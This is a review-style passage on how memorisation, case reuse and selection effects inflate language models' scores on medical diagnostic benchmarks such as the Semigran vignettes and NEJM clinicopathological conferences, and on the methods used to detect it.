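Two DeepSeek models did far worse in consultations than when given that intake information. The published differences imply that GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Flash all scored between 64% and 67% on the one-message version. In consultations, they scored 80.2%, 29.4% and 18.0% respectively.

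Poor questioning does not seem to explain the difference. DeepSeek V4 Pro raised 87.8% of the topics that the clinicians considered essential, more than GPT-5.4 did, but it completed all the required tool steps in only 13.8% of cases. It may have had more trouble with the software than with the patient. How well a model appears to interview also evidently depends a great deal on the benchmark. In *Hx2Dx*, the slightly newer DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the smallest loss of any model, while GPT-6 Luna, from the same developer as GPT-5.4, had the largest.

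The best models still leave out parts of the work-up. Claude Opus 5 met all of the clinicians' requirements in only 29.4% of cases, mainly because it completed every required tool step in 44.1%. Scoring is all-or-nothing here too. The median number of required steps was five, and a model that independently completed each of five steps 85% of the time would score 44%. A model could therefore score 29.4% overall while doing most of what the clinicians wanted in nearly every case. Even so, Claude Opus 5 often reached a correct diagnosis without a test or question that the clinicians considered necessary.

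## Why are fixed cases exposed to memorisation and reuse?

Interactive tests hide most of a case from the model, but the case has often already been published. A fixed case keeps the same wording and answer for as long as researchers use it, while developers keep training new models on newer text. Cases that no model could have seen in one year may be in the training data a few years later. Long use also gives developers time to adjust their products to the test.

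### How a case reaches a model

One of the Semigran cases is a four-year-old boy with a week of stomach pain and diarrhoea that turned bloody after the first day. He ate a hamburger at the county fair three days before the symptoms started. The reference diagnosis is haemolytic uraemic syndrome, a complication of some food-borne infections that can damage the kidneys.

A model can learn a case most directly from a page that contains both the case and its answer. Language models learn by predicting the next words in their training text, so a page that gives the boy's story and then his diagnosis trains the model to produce that diagnosis after those words. Rutledge (2024), in *Diagnostic accuracy of GPT-4 on common clinical scenarios and challenging cases*, reports that a Google search for the text of any Semigran case leads to the case and its correct diagnosis on the website of a well-known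 medical publication. Rutledge concludes that the cases were "almost certainly" in GPT-4's training data. This is a reasonable inference, though OpenAI does not publish its training data.

Every study that prints its cases adds another copy. The appendix to *Computer-assisted diagnosis* prints the boy's case under a heading that names his disease, followed by a version in a parent's words, ChatGPT's replies and their scores. Researchers also publish test questions in code repositories. In *From Guidelines to Guarantees*, Lundin, Nakakana and Chabot-Couture (2025) turned World Health Organization guidelines on childhood illness into multiple-choice questions, and put both the question generator and a set of its questions on GitHub.

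An article can also reveal answers without reprinting the cases. In their 2023 study of the MSD Manual cases, Rao and colleagues mention that the 28-year-old man with a testicular mass has testicular cancer, and that the 31-year-old woman with recurrent headaches has a phaeochromocytoma, a rare tumour that usually grows in the adrenal gland. Their supplement lists the title, age, gender and final diagnosis for all 36 cases. A model could learn those answers without seeing the manual.

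Paraphrases are harder to trace than exact copies. Semigran and colleagues took their cases from teaching materials and a medical website, so versions of some were probably online before 2015. Deleting every exact copy of the 2015 text from the training data would miss those versions, as well as the patient versions written for ChatGPT. Researchers can also reword cases to make them harder to recognise, as Wang, Yang and Guo (2026) did with 56 published Chinese cases in *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*. They cut titles and treatment discussions and replaced specialist terms with patients' language. A model that knows only the exact wording should then fail to recognise a case, but the same findings still appear together, so a model might still recognise the combination.

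After the main training, developers usually fine-tune a model, which means training it further on questions with known answers. Lundin and colleagues point out that medical multiple-choice sets are used both to train models and to compare them. Developers are supposed to keep the test questions separate, but exam questions resemble one another, and a training question about a long flight and a swollen calf may be nearly the same as a test question. A model trained on thousands of such questions also learns the habits of case writers, who seldom mention a flight unless it matters. This probably raises its scores on vignettes more than it helps with patients.

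Even if a model didn't see the case in training, it can use web search to look up the boy's story during the test and find the answer, as Rutledge did. Rao and colleagues switched search off in their 2026 study, which prevents such lookups but not the other forms of exposure.

Running a test can also expose a case that was private. Rutledge typed 36 unpublished cases into the ChatGPT website in January 2024. OpenAI could use conversations on that site for training unless the user opted out, and Rutledge doesn't report opting out. By default, OpenAI did not train on data sent through its interface for programmers, which many researchers use instead.

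### Recalling a case and knowing the medicine

A model may recognise the boy's illness because it has read many accounts of haemolytic uraemic syndrome, in which case it has learned medicine much as a student does from textbooks. That knowledge should also work for a six-year-old girl who ate undercooked beef at a barbecue. If the model has only learned to follow "county fair" and "hamburger" with the name of a disease, it may fail on the girl, although it gets the same mark for the boy. That mark is then little evidence of how well the model would diagnose a patient whose case is worded differently.

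Lundin and colleagues make a similar distinction between surface-form contamination, where the test question is in the training data, and relationship-level contamination, where the model has learned the underlying medical facts from the source documents. Rewording the questions helps against the first kind but can't remove the second. For a test of diagnosis, "contamination" seems the wrong word for the second kind, since a diagnostician is supposed to know those facts. The second kind does matter when guidelines change, because a model may have learned only the old version.

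In 2023, Rao and colleagues listed as a limitation that most of the MSD Manual cases were available online, but argued that it was "immaterial" whether ChatGPT had trained on them. They were studying how a current tool performs, and they considered agreement with the manual desirable however it came about, because the manual represents the standard of care. This argument is fair if the question is whether ChatGPT gives the manual's answers to the manual's cases. But they also presented the results as a pilot of how such models might perform in practice, where patients' cases are not in the manual.

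A model may be unable to recall a case even if it was in the training data, so a publication date can show only that the model had the opportunity to learn the case. *Computer-assisted diagnosis* reports that ChatGPT, given the boy's case more than seven years after its publication, suggested an infection from contaminated food and never named the syndrome. The prompt used the parent's version, which leaves out his mild anaemia, so ChatGPT may have failed to connect the two texts, or it may never have memorised the original.

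### The Semigran cases from 2015 to 2024

The Semigran cases and their answers have been public since 2015. These are some of the tests that have used them:

| When | Who or what answered | Cases used |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 23 symptom checkers | The original 45 |
| By 2016 | Physicians | 43 cases |
| February to March 2020 | 12 symptom checkers | 44 of the originals and 6 new ones |
| June to December 2020 | 22 symptom checkers | All 45, with details added |
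| By 2021 | 91 people without medical training | All 45 |
| From December 2022 | ChatGPT | All 45, rewritten as patients' questions |
| November 2023 | GPT-4, Llama 2 and three other models | All 45 |
| January 2024 | GPT-4 | All 45 |

Kopka and Feufel also count a study of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, among those that used the set. Reuse encourages further reuse. For example, *Importance of Patient History in Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Medical Diagnosis* gives the set's use in earlier studies as one reason for choosing it.

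In the January 2024 test, Rutledge found that GPT-4 put the correct diagnosis first in 43 of the 45 cases and in its top three in all 45. Physicians had scored 72.1% and 84.3% on these two measures. Top-three accuracy on these cases can no longer show that a later model is better, whether GPT-4 reached its score by recall or by skill.

The problem is older than language models. *Accuracy of online symptom checkers and the potential impact on service utilisation*, a British study, reported a belief that some app developers had used the Semigran cases to build and check their products. The researchers thought this had little effect on their results, because six of their cases were new, the apps' performance still varied widely, and average accuracy was about the same as in 2015. The stable average is the strongest of these arguments. Six new cases out of 50 dilute the effect only slightly,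 and performance would probably also vary widely if only some developers had used the cases. The most accurate app put the correct diagnosis first 72% of the time and the least accurate 22%, and nobody outside the companies knows how much of that gap came from developers using the cases.

Schmieding and colleagues raised the same concern about diagnosis. On the Semigran cases, the median app put the right diagnosis first 35.5% of the time in 2015 and 45.5% in 2020. Another 2020 evaluation, which mixed some of the old cases with new ones, found a median of 34.3%. Tuning to the old cases would produce this pattern, but the two 2020 studies also tested different apps.

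### A different set of 45

The preprint *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* (2025) reports tests of 16 ChatGPT models on "45 validated vignettes". Kopka and colleagues explain in the published version that these are the 45 Reddit posts from June 2023. A reader could easily mistake them for the Semigran cases, which also number 45, because Kopka and colleagues wanted a set comparable in size to earlier ones. The published version covers 22 models and gives o1-mini's top score as 74%, compared with 78% in the preprint.

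The posts were public before the training cutoffs of most of these models, so those models could have been trained on them. But the reference answers came from two physicians who rated the cases for the research team, so memorising a post and its replies would not necessarily give a model the answer that the researchers counted as correct.

### The MSD Manual cases and the CPCs

Rao and colleagues gave ChatGPT 36 MSD Manual cases in January 2023, and 34 of them were already online by its training cutoff of September 2021. For the 2026 study, the group took 29 cases from the manual's January 2025 update and presented the questions exactly as written. Some of the 21 models came out before that update, but they could have learned from earlier versions of the same pages. The newest models came out more than two years after the 2023 article, which was another source of answers to any cases used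 in both studies.

The *New England Journal of Medicine* has published its CPCs continuously since 1923, according to *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025). *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023) describes them as lightly edited transcripts of conferences at Massachusetts General Hospital. They usually end with a diagnosis that pathologists have confirmed, so each case becomes available with its answer, at least to the journal's subscribers.

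Miller and colleagues tested INTERNIST-1 on CPCs from 1969, and researchers have used the series ever since. They have reused the cases from 2021 and 2022 especially often. An early study gave 70 of them to GPT-4. *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions* (2023) used 69 cases from the same two years, chosen by the same criteria, to test a version of GPT-4 that can read images. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* reused the original 70 to test o1-preview, and SDBench includes consecutive CPCs from 2017 to 2025, a range that covers both years. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) also used cases from the journal, but sorted them by whether they were published before or after each model's training cutoff.

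The supply of new CPCs is the series' main advantage over the other two sets, but each case is new only briefly. The journal published the case of a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness on June 26, 2025, and Nori and colleagues ran MAI-DxO on it the same day, before any model could have trained on it. Their preprint, which is free to read, includes the full exchange between the system and the gatekeeper.

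### The best of twenty equal systems

Reuse can inflate scores even if the cases were in no model's training data. Suppose a company has 20 systems, each with a long-run accuracy of 80%. It tests them all on the same 45 cases and keeps the one with the highest score. Luck alone gives each score a standard error of about 6 points. On average, the best of the 20 will get about 41 of the 45 cases right, or roughly 90%. Its expected score on 45 new cases is still 80%, so the company may wrongly believe it has found a better system.

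For *k* equally good systems with accuracy *p* on *n* cases, the expected best score is roughly

*p* + *c*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *c* is the expected maximum of *k* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.16 for 5 systems, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. The formula runs slightly high for small sets, so the table gives corrected figures for systems whose true accuracy is 80%.

| Systems compared | Expected best score on 45 cases | Expected best score on 400 cases |
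|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87% | 82% |
| 20 | 90% | 84% |
| 100 | 93% | 85% |

The calculation assumes that the systems' mistakes are independent, which they seldom are. If the 20 systems are one model with 20 different prompts, most answers will be the same each time. Suppose the model always gets 31 of the 45 cases right and 4 wrong, and has an even chance of getting each of the other 10 right with each prompt. The expected best score is then 86%, still 6 points too high.

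Developers routinely make this kind of choice when they pick a prompt, a model or when to stop training. Reporting all 20 scores would be honest and would let readers allow for luck. The usual precaution is to make the choices on one group of cases and report results on another. Nori and colleagues had enough CPCs to set aside 56 for testing, but splitting a set of 45 would leave few cases in each group.

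A small set of cases can favour a particular method. Kopka and colleagues (2026) tried several rules for combining the ten answers that each model gave to each Reddit post. Taking the most common answer made almost no difference on average, while taking the most urgent one lowered accuracy by 6 points and taking the least urgent one raised it by 4. They suggest that developers could combine answers in this way to improve accuracy. But they found the least-urgent rule to be best and estimated its benefit on the same 45 posts, only two of which describe emergencies. The models were usually too cautious when they made mistakes on this set, so a rule that favours less urgent answers was likely to help. Among patients with more emergencies, the same rule could discard a correct warning because one of the ten answers was reassuring.

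Selection effects can also carry over from one study to the next. *Evaluating the use of red flags by online symptom checkers*, a 2025 study, picked four symptom checkers because they had performed well in earlier evaluations, then tested them on 51 vignettes, 90% of which came from published evaluations. If any of those vignettes had raised the four checkers' earlier scores, by luck or by tuning, they would have raised their scores again.

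### Why expert-written sets are especially exposed

Memorising a few cases can raise the score on a small set considerably. If a model has memorised five cases that it would otherwise have got wrong, its score rises by 11 points on a set of 45 and by half a point on a set of 1,000. A small set is also easy to copy in full, and it can fit in a single appendix.

Replacing the cases takes a lot of expert work. Hammoud and colleagues needed seven physicians to review their 400 cases. Lundin and colleagues tried to automate part of the work, but software could not reliably extract the logic of the flowcharts in the 80-page guideline handbook, so a physician with over 15 years of practice converted the handbook by hand. Teams without such help will usually reuse an existing set.

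The wording is also unusually easy to recognise. Many web pages describe bloody diarrhoea in children, but very few mention a four-year-old, a county fair and a hamburger together. Those details let a search engine, or a model that has seen the text, identify the case. Language models are more likely to memorise text that appears many times in their training data, so each reprint adds to the risk.

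Researchers nevertheless have good reasons to publish cases in full. *Computer-assisted diagnosis* includes its vignettes, replies and reasoning in an appendix because other clinicians might disagree with the marking. Keeping them secret would have protected against memorisation, but nobody outside the group could then have noticed the mistaken abscess in the rewritten sore-throat case.

### Comparison across years

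Reusing the same cases lets researchers compare systems from different years without wondering whether one test was harder. Schmieding and colleagues repeated the Semigran test for this reason, with the same answer key. Median triage accuracy was 59.1% for the apps of 2015 and 55.8% for those of 2020. The balance between types of error changed more than accuracy did. Apps that could recommend self-care overestimated urgency 2.8 times for each time they underestimated it in 2015, but only 1.1 times in 2020. This change would have been harder to see in a study with new cases and a different urgency scale.

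Contamination makes a finding of no progress more convincing, because any practice on the old cases should have raised the 2020 scores. A finding of improvement is harder to interpret. On the 70 CPCs from 2021 and 2022, GPT-4 gave the exact diagnosis or something very close in 72.9% of cases, and o1-preview did so in 88.6%. The original GPT-4's training data mostly ended in September 2021, before the journal had published most of these cases, but o1-preview's main training data ran to October 2023 and could have included all 70. Some of the 16-point gain could therefore be recall, although o1-preview did not do significantly worse on CPCs published after its cutoff.

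## How is memorisation detected, and how far has it raised scores?

The developers of leading models do not publish their training data, so outside researchers usually have to infer memorisation from a model's behaviour. Some compare the model's scores on cases it could have seen in training with its scores on cases it could not have seen, which gives an estimate of how much memorisation has raised the scores. Others try to make the model reproduce the text of a case. This can show that the model has stored some of the wording, but not whether that helped it with the diagnosis, or by how much.

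### CPCs before and after the cutoff

In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) tested o1-preview on 143 clinicopathological conferences (CPCs) published between 2021 and September 2024. Some were published before the model's training cutoff in October 2023 and some after. According to the preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, the model listed the correct diagnosis for 79.8% of the CPCs from before the cutoff and 73.5% of those from after it, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.59).

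The main text of the preprint doesn't give the number of cases on each side. The only split that fits both percentages and the published total of 78.3% is 87 correct out of 109 earlier cases and 25 out of 34 later ones. A chi-squared test with a continuity correction on those counts also gives P = 0.59. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.798 × 0.202/109 + 0.735 × 0.265/34) ≈ 0.085

The difference is therefore 6.3 points, with a 95% interval from about −10 to +23, which is consistent both with no inflation and with an inflation of 20 points.

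With so few later cases, the comparison could easily have missed a real effect. If memorisation had added 10 points to the score on the earlier cases, a study of this size would have found a significant difference only about one time in five. Raising that to four times in five would require roughly 290 cases on each side of the cutoff. The journal published about 38 suitable CPCs a year over this period, so collecting the later group would take more than seven years, and very few people would still be using the model by then.

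The scoring rule may also have hidden some effects of memorisation, because a correct diagnosis counted anywhere on the list. If memorisation moved the correct disease from fifth place to first on o1-preview's list, the score would not change. Comparing how often the first diagnosis was correct might have been more sensitive.

A cutoff comparison also assumes that the two groups of cases differ only in date. The later CPCs could have been harder by chance, and developers may add newer text after the main training stage.

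A non-significant difference also doesn't show that two scores are about equal. To test for that, researchers can use an equivalence test, in which they choose the largest difference they would ignore, in either direction, and check whether the whole confidence interval for the difference falls within that limit. Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik (2026), in *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, planned such a test with 50 published questions and 50 new ones, which five models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered in English and Turkish. Fifty questions per group is still a small sample. For a model that gets 90% of both groups right, the interval extends about 12 points either side of the measured difference. Translating the questions or adding models doesn't increase the number of distinct questions.

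### Asking a model to continue a case

A completion test for memorisation gives a model the opening of a case and asks for the next sentence. For example, if a model is given the opening of the Semigran case about a boy with bloody diarrhoea and supplies the county fair and the hamburger from the original, it has almost certainly trained on the text, because nobody could infer both details from the symptoms. Failing the test is much weaker evidence against memorisation, because a model may have learned which diagnosis goes with the case without being able to recite the text.

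Chiu and colleagues ran a completion test on the published case reports behind VivaBench. They gave six models the title and first sentence of each report and asked for the second sentence exactly as published. One version of the prompt gave the source only as the PubMed database, and another named the journal. They scored each answer's similarity to the original sentence partly with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. It is 1 for identical texts and 0 for texts with no words in common.

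Average ROUGE-L scores ranged from 0.08 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.18 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Naming the journal raised Gemini's average from 0.15 to 0.18 and changed the other models' averages by at most 0.01. Chiu and colleagues read the 10% of cases with the most similar replies and found no exact matches. When asked for each report's journal and authors, the models often invented references. Chiu and colleagues concluded that the models were unlikely to have memorised the reports directly.

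However, any two sentences from case reports are likely to share some words, and Chiu and colleagues didn't measure how many. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *EarlyDx*, which uses emergency department records from MIMIC, the hospital collection that also supplied SDBench's second case set. They cut 200 radiology reports off halfway through the findings, asked three models to continue them, and compared each continuation with the hidden half and with a random report from the same collection. The table gives lengths in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

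| Model | Average longest match with the hidden half | Average longest match with a random report | Exact ten-token matches with the hidden half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-550B | 2.9 | 1.6 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.2 | 1.7 | 3.2% |

No continuation shared ten tokens in a row with a random report. The longest match with a hidden half was twelve tokens, which is short enough to be a stock phrase for normal findings. The random report is also an imperfect control, because it may describe a different part of the body. The first half of a chest X-ray report makes some phrases likely in the second half, so some of the extra similarity to the hidden half could come from good guesses. Li, Guo and colleagues concluded that the matches did not establish memorisation, but that they could not exclude prior exposure for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They added that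 no test based only on a model's replies could rule out exposure that had shaped its behaviour without making it recite the text.

They also gave two reasons to think that memorisation had little effect on their results. One was that Nemotron, which had no exact matches, was not the weakest model in the study, but this depends on the measure. Nemotron scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8 when extra diagnoses counted against a model, but Claude found the largest share of the recorded diagnoses, followed by GPT-5.5 and then Nemotron. The models' average matches with the hidden text follow the same order, although with only three models this could easily be a coincidence.

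The other reason was that memory should help most with diagnoses that a patient's record doesn't state, and models without special training found only 3% to 31% of those. This is good evidence against large-scale recall of patients together with their diagnoses. But MIMIC keeps diagnoses in a separate table from the radiology reports, so a model could have memorised a report without learning the patient's diagnosis.

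Sarma, Hanss and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models*, ran a completion test on 106 expert-written vignettes from a book of psychiatry teaching cases. They cut each vignette after the third sentence and again at the halfway point, and each time asked the models to give the next two or three sentences word for word. GPT-4.1, o3-pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reproduce any sentences. Their average ROUGE-L scores were between 0.106 and 0.154.

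The prompt also told the models to write a plausible continuation if they did not recognise the text, so a model that partly remembered a case might have made something up. Sarma and colleagues call the results reassuring but still list contamination as a possible limitation. The book's vignettes are not licensed for training, whereas the Semigran cases are freely available online, so the psychiatric result is a poor guide to whether models have memorised those cases.

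### Testing models with known training data

In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine Prevalence Characteristics and Implications*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) studied models whose medical training texts they knew. Knowing these texts makes it possible to see how often a completion test misses text that a model has trained on.

One of the models Li, Qian and colleagues tested was Meditron-7B, a version of Llama 2 with extra training on clinical guidelines and medical articles. They gave it 50 tokens from a training document and checked whether its continuation contained at least 30 consecutive tokens of the original. For clinical guidelines, this happened in 10.48% of tests, compared with 1.23% for Llama 2. For full articles from PubMed Central, a free archive of medical papers, the rates were 0.25% for Meditron-7B and 0.18% for Llama 2.

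A completion test on those articles would have shown almost no sign that Meditron-7B had trained on them. VivaBench's cases also come from journal articles, so the low similarity Chiu and colleagues found is roughly what one would expect whether or not their models had trained on the reports. Memorisation increased with model size, so the newest commercial models may reproduce more. Meditron-70B, which is ten times as large as Meditron-7B, had a memorisation rate of 0.41% on the articles and 21.78% on the guidelines.

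Repetition seems to explain much of the difference in memorisation between guidelines and articles. Li, Qian and colleagues read 400 long matches from the guidelines and found that 192 were the same website disclaimer. A model can therefore have a high memorisation rate without having memorised much medical knowledge. They call such recall uninformative, and distinguish it from beneficial recall of medical knowledge and harmful recall of patients' details or test material.

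The researchers also fine-tuned Med-Llama-3-8B on MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam. They then removed an answer option from each of 2,000 questions and asked the model to fill it in. It reproduced the missing option exactly 15.0% of the time, compared with 6.5% for the general Llama 3 model. Only 4.2% of its continuations had 30 matching tokens, compared with 3.1% for Llama 3. Recovering a missing option was therefore a more sensitive test for short exam questions than reciting a long passage.

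Even so, some missing options are easy to guess. The original LLaMA model, whose public fine-tuning data includes neither exam set, recovered 2.8% of the options in MedQA and 6.0% in MedMCQA. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B recovered 14.2% in MedQA before Li, Qian and colleagues trained it, nearly as much as Med-Llama-3-8B did after its training. The OpenAI model may have seen the questions in earlier training, or it may be better at guessing what the wrong options would be.

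How much a model memorises also depends on how its developers train it. The released version of PMC-LLaMA-13B reproduced long passages from MedQA questions in 18.2% of tests. When Li, Qian and colleagues trained the same model on the same questions, the rate was 3.0%. They suspect the original developers trained the released version for too long.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained Med-Llama-3-8B on 10,000 hospital records from Yale and tested it on other patients. Its diagnostic accuracy on those patients peaked after seven passes through the records. Three more passes lowered accuracy but raised the memorisation rate from 7.5% to 11.6%. If a benchmark had included the training records, the model's score could have risen during those extra passes.

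Practice on similar questions can raise a score. In the same study, Meditron-7B got 27% of the MedQA test questions right before fine-tuning on the separate training questions and 47% afterwards. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so part of this gain may have come from learning to answer in the required format. A search for memorised test questions would not detect the gain, whatever its causes.

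### Rebuilding an exam question from its choices

Researchers can't check most commercial models against known training data. In *From Small to Large* (November 2026), Nananukul and Kejriwal showed models only the answer choices and asked them to reconstruct the hidden question. They reasoned that if a model succeeds, the question was probably in its training data.

A study tested 14 models from six developers on 3,076 questions in September 2026, and based most of its analysis on 12 of the models. The questions came from MedQA, MedMCQA, MedBullets (a set of licensing-exam practice questions) and PubMedQA, where the answer is always yes, no or maybe. Each model answered the questions in the usual multiple-choice form. For the 2,576 questions outside PubMedQA, it also answered without seeing the choices and tried to rebuild each question from the choices alone. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the free-text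 answers and the reconstructions. A veterinarian reviewed 50 of its verdicts on free-text answers, agreed with 49 and called the other borderline.

The table gives results for six of the models on those 2,576 questions.

| Model | Correct with choices | Correct without choices | Questions rebuilt | Correct with choices, on questions not rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.8% | 65.9% | 25.9% | 88.6% |
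| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 89.6% | 60.7% | 26.8% | 88.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.9% | 60.0% | 21.1% | 88.0% |
| MedGemma 27B | 86.1% | 48.5% | 17.9% | 84.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.5% | 53.4% | 17.3% | 83.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 30.1% | 9.3% | 61.6% |

The best models rebuilt about a quarter of the questions. Consistent with memorisation, models that rebuilt more also tended to answer more correctly, and average multiple-choice accuracy across the twelve models was 7.4 points higher on the questions a model could rebuild than on the others. Without the answer choices, the difference was 14.5 points.

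A good guesser could also reconstruct a question from its answer choices without having seen it. If the choices are pulmonary embolism, pneumonia, a collapsed lung and a heart attack, anyone with medical training could propose a question about a patient with sudden breathlessness and chest pain. The judge accepted a reconstruction if it tested the same thing as the original, and the accepted ones contained on average only 18.5% of the original's words, with rarer words counting for more.

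Nananukul and Kejriwal's own checks suggest that the models guessed the questions rather than remembered them. They had Claude Opus 5.5 inspect 120 accepted reconstructions in two independent runs. In each run, it classed 107 as inferable from the choices and ordinary textbook associations, and found none with a distinctive detail of the original. This check is not decisive, because the models were instructed to write a minimal question and not to invent details about a patient. Those instructions may have kept out details that would reveal memorisation.

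They also ran a completion test on 180 of the questions, giving the models the first half of each question and asking them to finish it, with or without the dataset's name in the prompt. If the name helps a model retrieve stored text, completions should match the original more closely when the prompt includes it. The average ROUGE-L score was 0.224 with the name and 0.223 without it. Completions were nearly word-for-word in 10 of 2,160 attempts with the name and 4 of 2,160 without it.

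The most informative analysis compared models on the same question. If memory helps, models that can rebuild a question should answer it correctly more often than models that can't, but the analysis found no detectable advantage (odds ratio 1.07, P = 0.43). The 7.4-point difference therefore seems to come from the questions themselves, since a standard question about a well-known disease is easy to answer and its text is easy to guess from the answer choices. The study's discussion suggests that familiarity raised scores a little, but this result doesn't support that.

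The results on model size are similarly ambiguous. The larger model from each developer scored 8.7 points higher on average than the smaller one, and it also rebuilt more questions. But among the questions that only the larger model answered correctly, the share it rebuilt was 6.5 points lower than usual, on average. This might suggest that memory doesn't explain its lead, but those questions were too hard for the smaller model, and hard questions are generally more difficult to rebuild.

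Hiding the answer choices lowered average accuracy from 82.3% to 50.9%, a much larger effect than any the researchers could connect with memory. Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that much of a multiple-choice score comes from recognising the right choice or eliminating the others. The two medically specialised models, MedGemma 4B and 27B, lost the most, at 40.0 and 37.6 points. The lead of larger models over smaller ones grew from 10.1 to 13.4 points, so the choices had made the gap look smaller than it was.

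Some of the fall in scores when the answer choices are removed comes from questions that cannot be answered without them. One MedMCQA question asks for the true statement about a certain baby tooth. Many statements about that tooth are true, so nobody could know which one the key contains without seeing the choices. The fall is also poor evidence of memorisation. A model that had stored a question together with its answer would not need the choices, so heavy memorisation should have made the fall smaller.

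Mistakes in the answer keys can also help detect memorisation, because a model that has memorised a key should repeat its errors. All twelve models disagreed with the key on 107 of the 3,076 questions, and at least eight models chose the same alternative on 94 of those. Claude Opus 5.5 audited the keys and judged 18 of the 107 to be plainly wrong, which means that none of the models had repeated those 18 errors. In a random sample of 60 questions where every model matched the key, the audit found no faulty keys. The sample is small and the auditor is a language model, but the result doesn't look like widespread memorisation.

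### Changing the case or its options

Researchers can also change a detail, such as the county fair in the boy's case, and see whether accuracy falls. A fall suggests the model relied on the original wording, but a model that still succeeds may recognise the rest of the case. The test works best when a doctor has checked that the change makes no medical difference.

Results from changing the answer options are harder to interpret. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was the right choice in 68 of them. Six models, including DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and GPT-4o, answered both versions of those 68 questions with a prompt to reason step by step, and were less accurate on the altered versions.

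A model that had memorised the original answer would do worse on the changed questions, but so might one that had never seen the originals. In the usual format, a model needs only to pick the best of four options, but after the change it has to be confident that every remaining option is wrong. If the options for the woman with the embolism were pneumonia, a collapsed lung, a heart attack and "None of the other answers", a cautious doctor might hesitate to rule out a heart attack before seeing an electrocardiogram. Nearly a third of the changed questions failed the clinician's check, which suggests that the remaining options are often defensible.

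Answer patterns learned in training could have the same effect. If "None of the other answers" is seldom correct in the questions a model was trained on, the model may avoid choosing it. Researchers could separate these explanations from memorisation by making the same change to newly written questions. If accuracy fell just as far on those, memorisation of the original questions could not explain the drop.

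### How much of a score could be memory?

The reconstruction study allows a rough estimate for exam questions. If the twelve models had answered every question as accurately as they answered the ones they couldn't rebuild, their average score would have been 81.0% instead of 82.3% with answer choices, and 48.4% instead of 50.9% without them. These differences of 1.3 and 2.5 points probably overstate the effect of memorisation, because the questions the models could rebuild also seem to have been easier.

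Memorisation could have raised scores by more than this. Language models learn text in reading order, so a model might recall the answer to a question even if it can't reconstruct the question from the choices. Still, the completion test and the faulty keys also suggest little direct recall, and a few points seems a reasonable guess for current models. Practice on similar questions and help from the answer choices probably raise scores considerably more.

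For CPCs, the estimate comes from o1-preview, which scored 78.3% overall. Memorisation could have raised its score only on the 109 cases from before its cutoff. If it raised the score on those cases by 6.3 points, it added 4.8 points to the overall score. At the top of the interval, it would have added about 17 points. o1-preview still listed the correct diagnosis for 25 of the 34 cases from after its cutoff, so most of its success on CPCs does not seem to depend on having seen the cases. Newer models have later cutoffs and need their own comparisons.

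The evidence on other case reports is weaker. The VivaBench test showed little verbatim recall, but the results for Meditron show that a model can train on journal articles and still reproduce almost none of their text. Nobody can convert a low similarity score into an estimate of how many points memorisation added to a benchmark score.

The effect of memorisation on scores is least certain for expert-written vignettes. Tests found no verbatim recall of the psychiatric cases, and none of these studies tested the Semigran set. GPT-4 scored 43 out of 45 on that set in January 2024, about 11 cases more than the physicians' accuracy would give. Recalling about 11 short cases could therefore account for its entire lead.

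## Do private, renewed or generated cases solve the problem?

Outside researchers may never learn how much of GPT-4's score on the Semigran cases came from memory, but they can test models on cases that were not in the training data. They can keep the cases secret, replace them often, or generate new ones for each test.

### The six Berner cases

Berner and colleagues never published the 105 case summaries they used to test four diagnostic programs in 1994. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, used six of them in a trial of whether access to GPT-4 helps doctors diagnose. Four physicians on the team each read at least 50 of the summaries and picked candidates, avoiding simple cases and extremely rare diseases. The team chose six because doctors in a pilot could finish no more than that in an hour. They also replaced phrases that gave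 the diagnosis away, such as "livedo reticularis", which became a purple, red, lacy rash.

Test-takers filled in a grid with three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. The scores are therefore percentages of available points, not of cases solved. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% per case, and physicians with their usual resources had 74%. Some of that gap may reflect thoroughness, because the physicians were working under time pressure. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* later reported a median of 97% for o1-preview on the same six cases.

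These results suggest that memorisation does not fully explain high scores on vignettes. Goh and colleagues ran their trial in November and December 2023, after o1-preview's main training data ended, so any leak from the trial would probably have come too late to help the model. Both models must have earned most of their points from general medical knowledge.

But six cases are far too few to rank the models. o1-preview led GPT-4 by an estimated 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 19 points behind to 28 points ahead. Marking a single case 30 points lower would lower a model's average by 5 points, and the two physicians who graded o1-preview agreed only moderately. o1-preview's lead of about 20 points over physicians with their usual resources was not statistically significant either. A median score of 97% also leaves almost no room for a better model to score higher.

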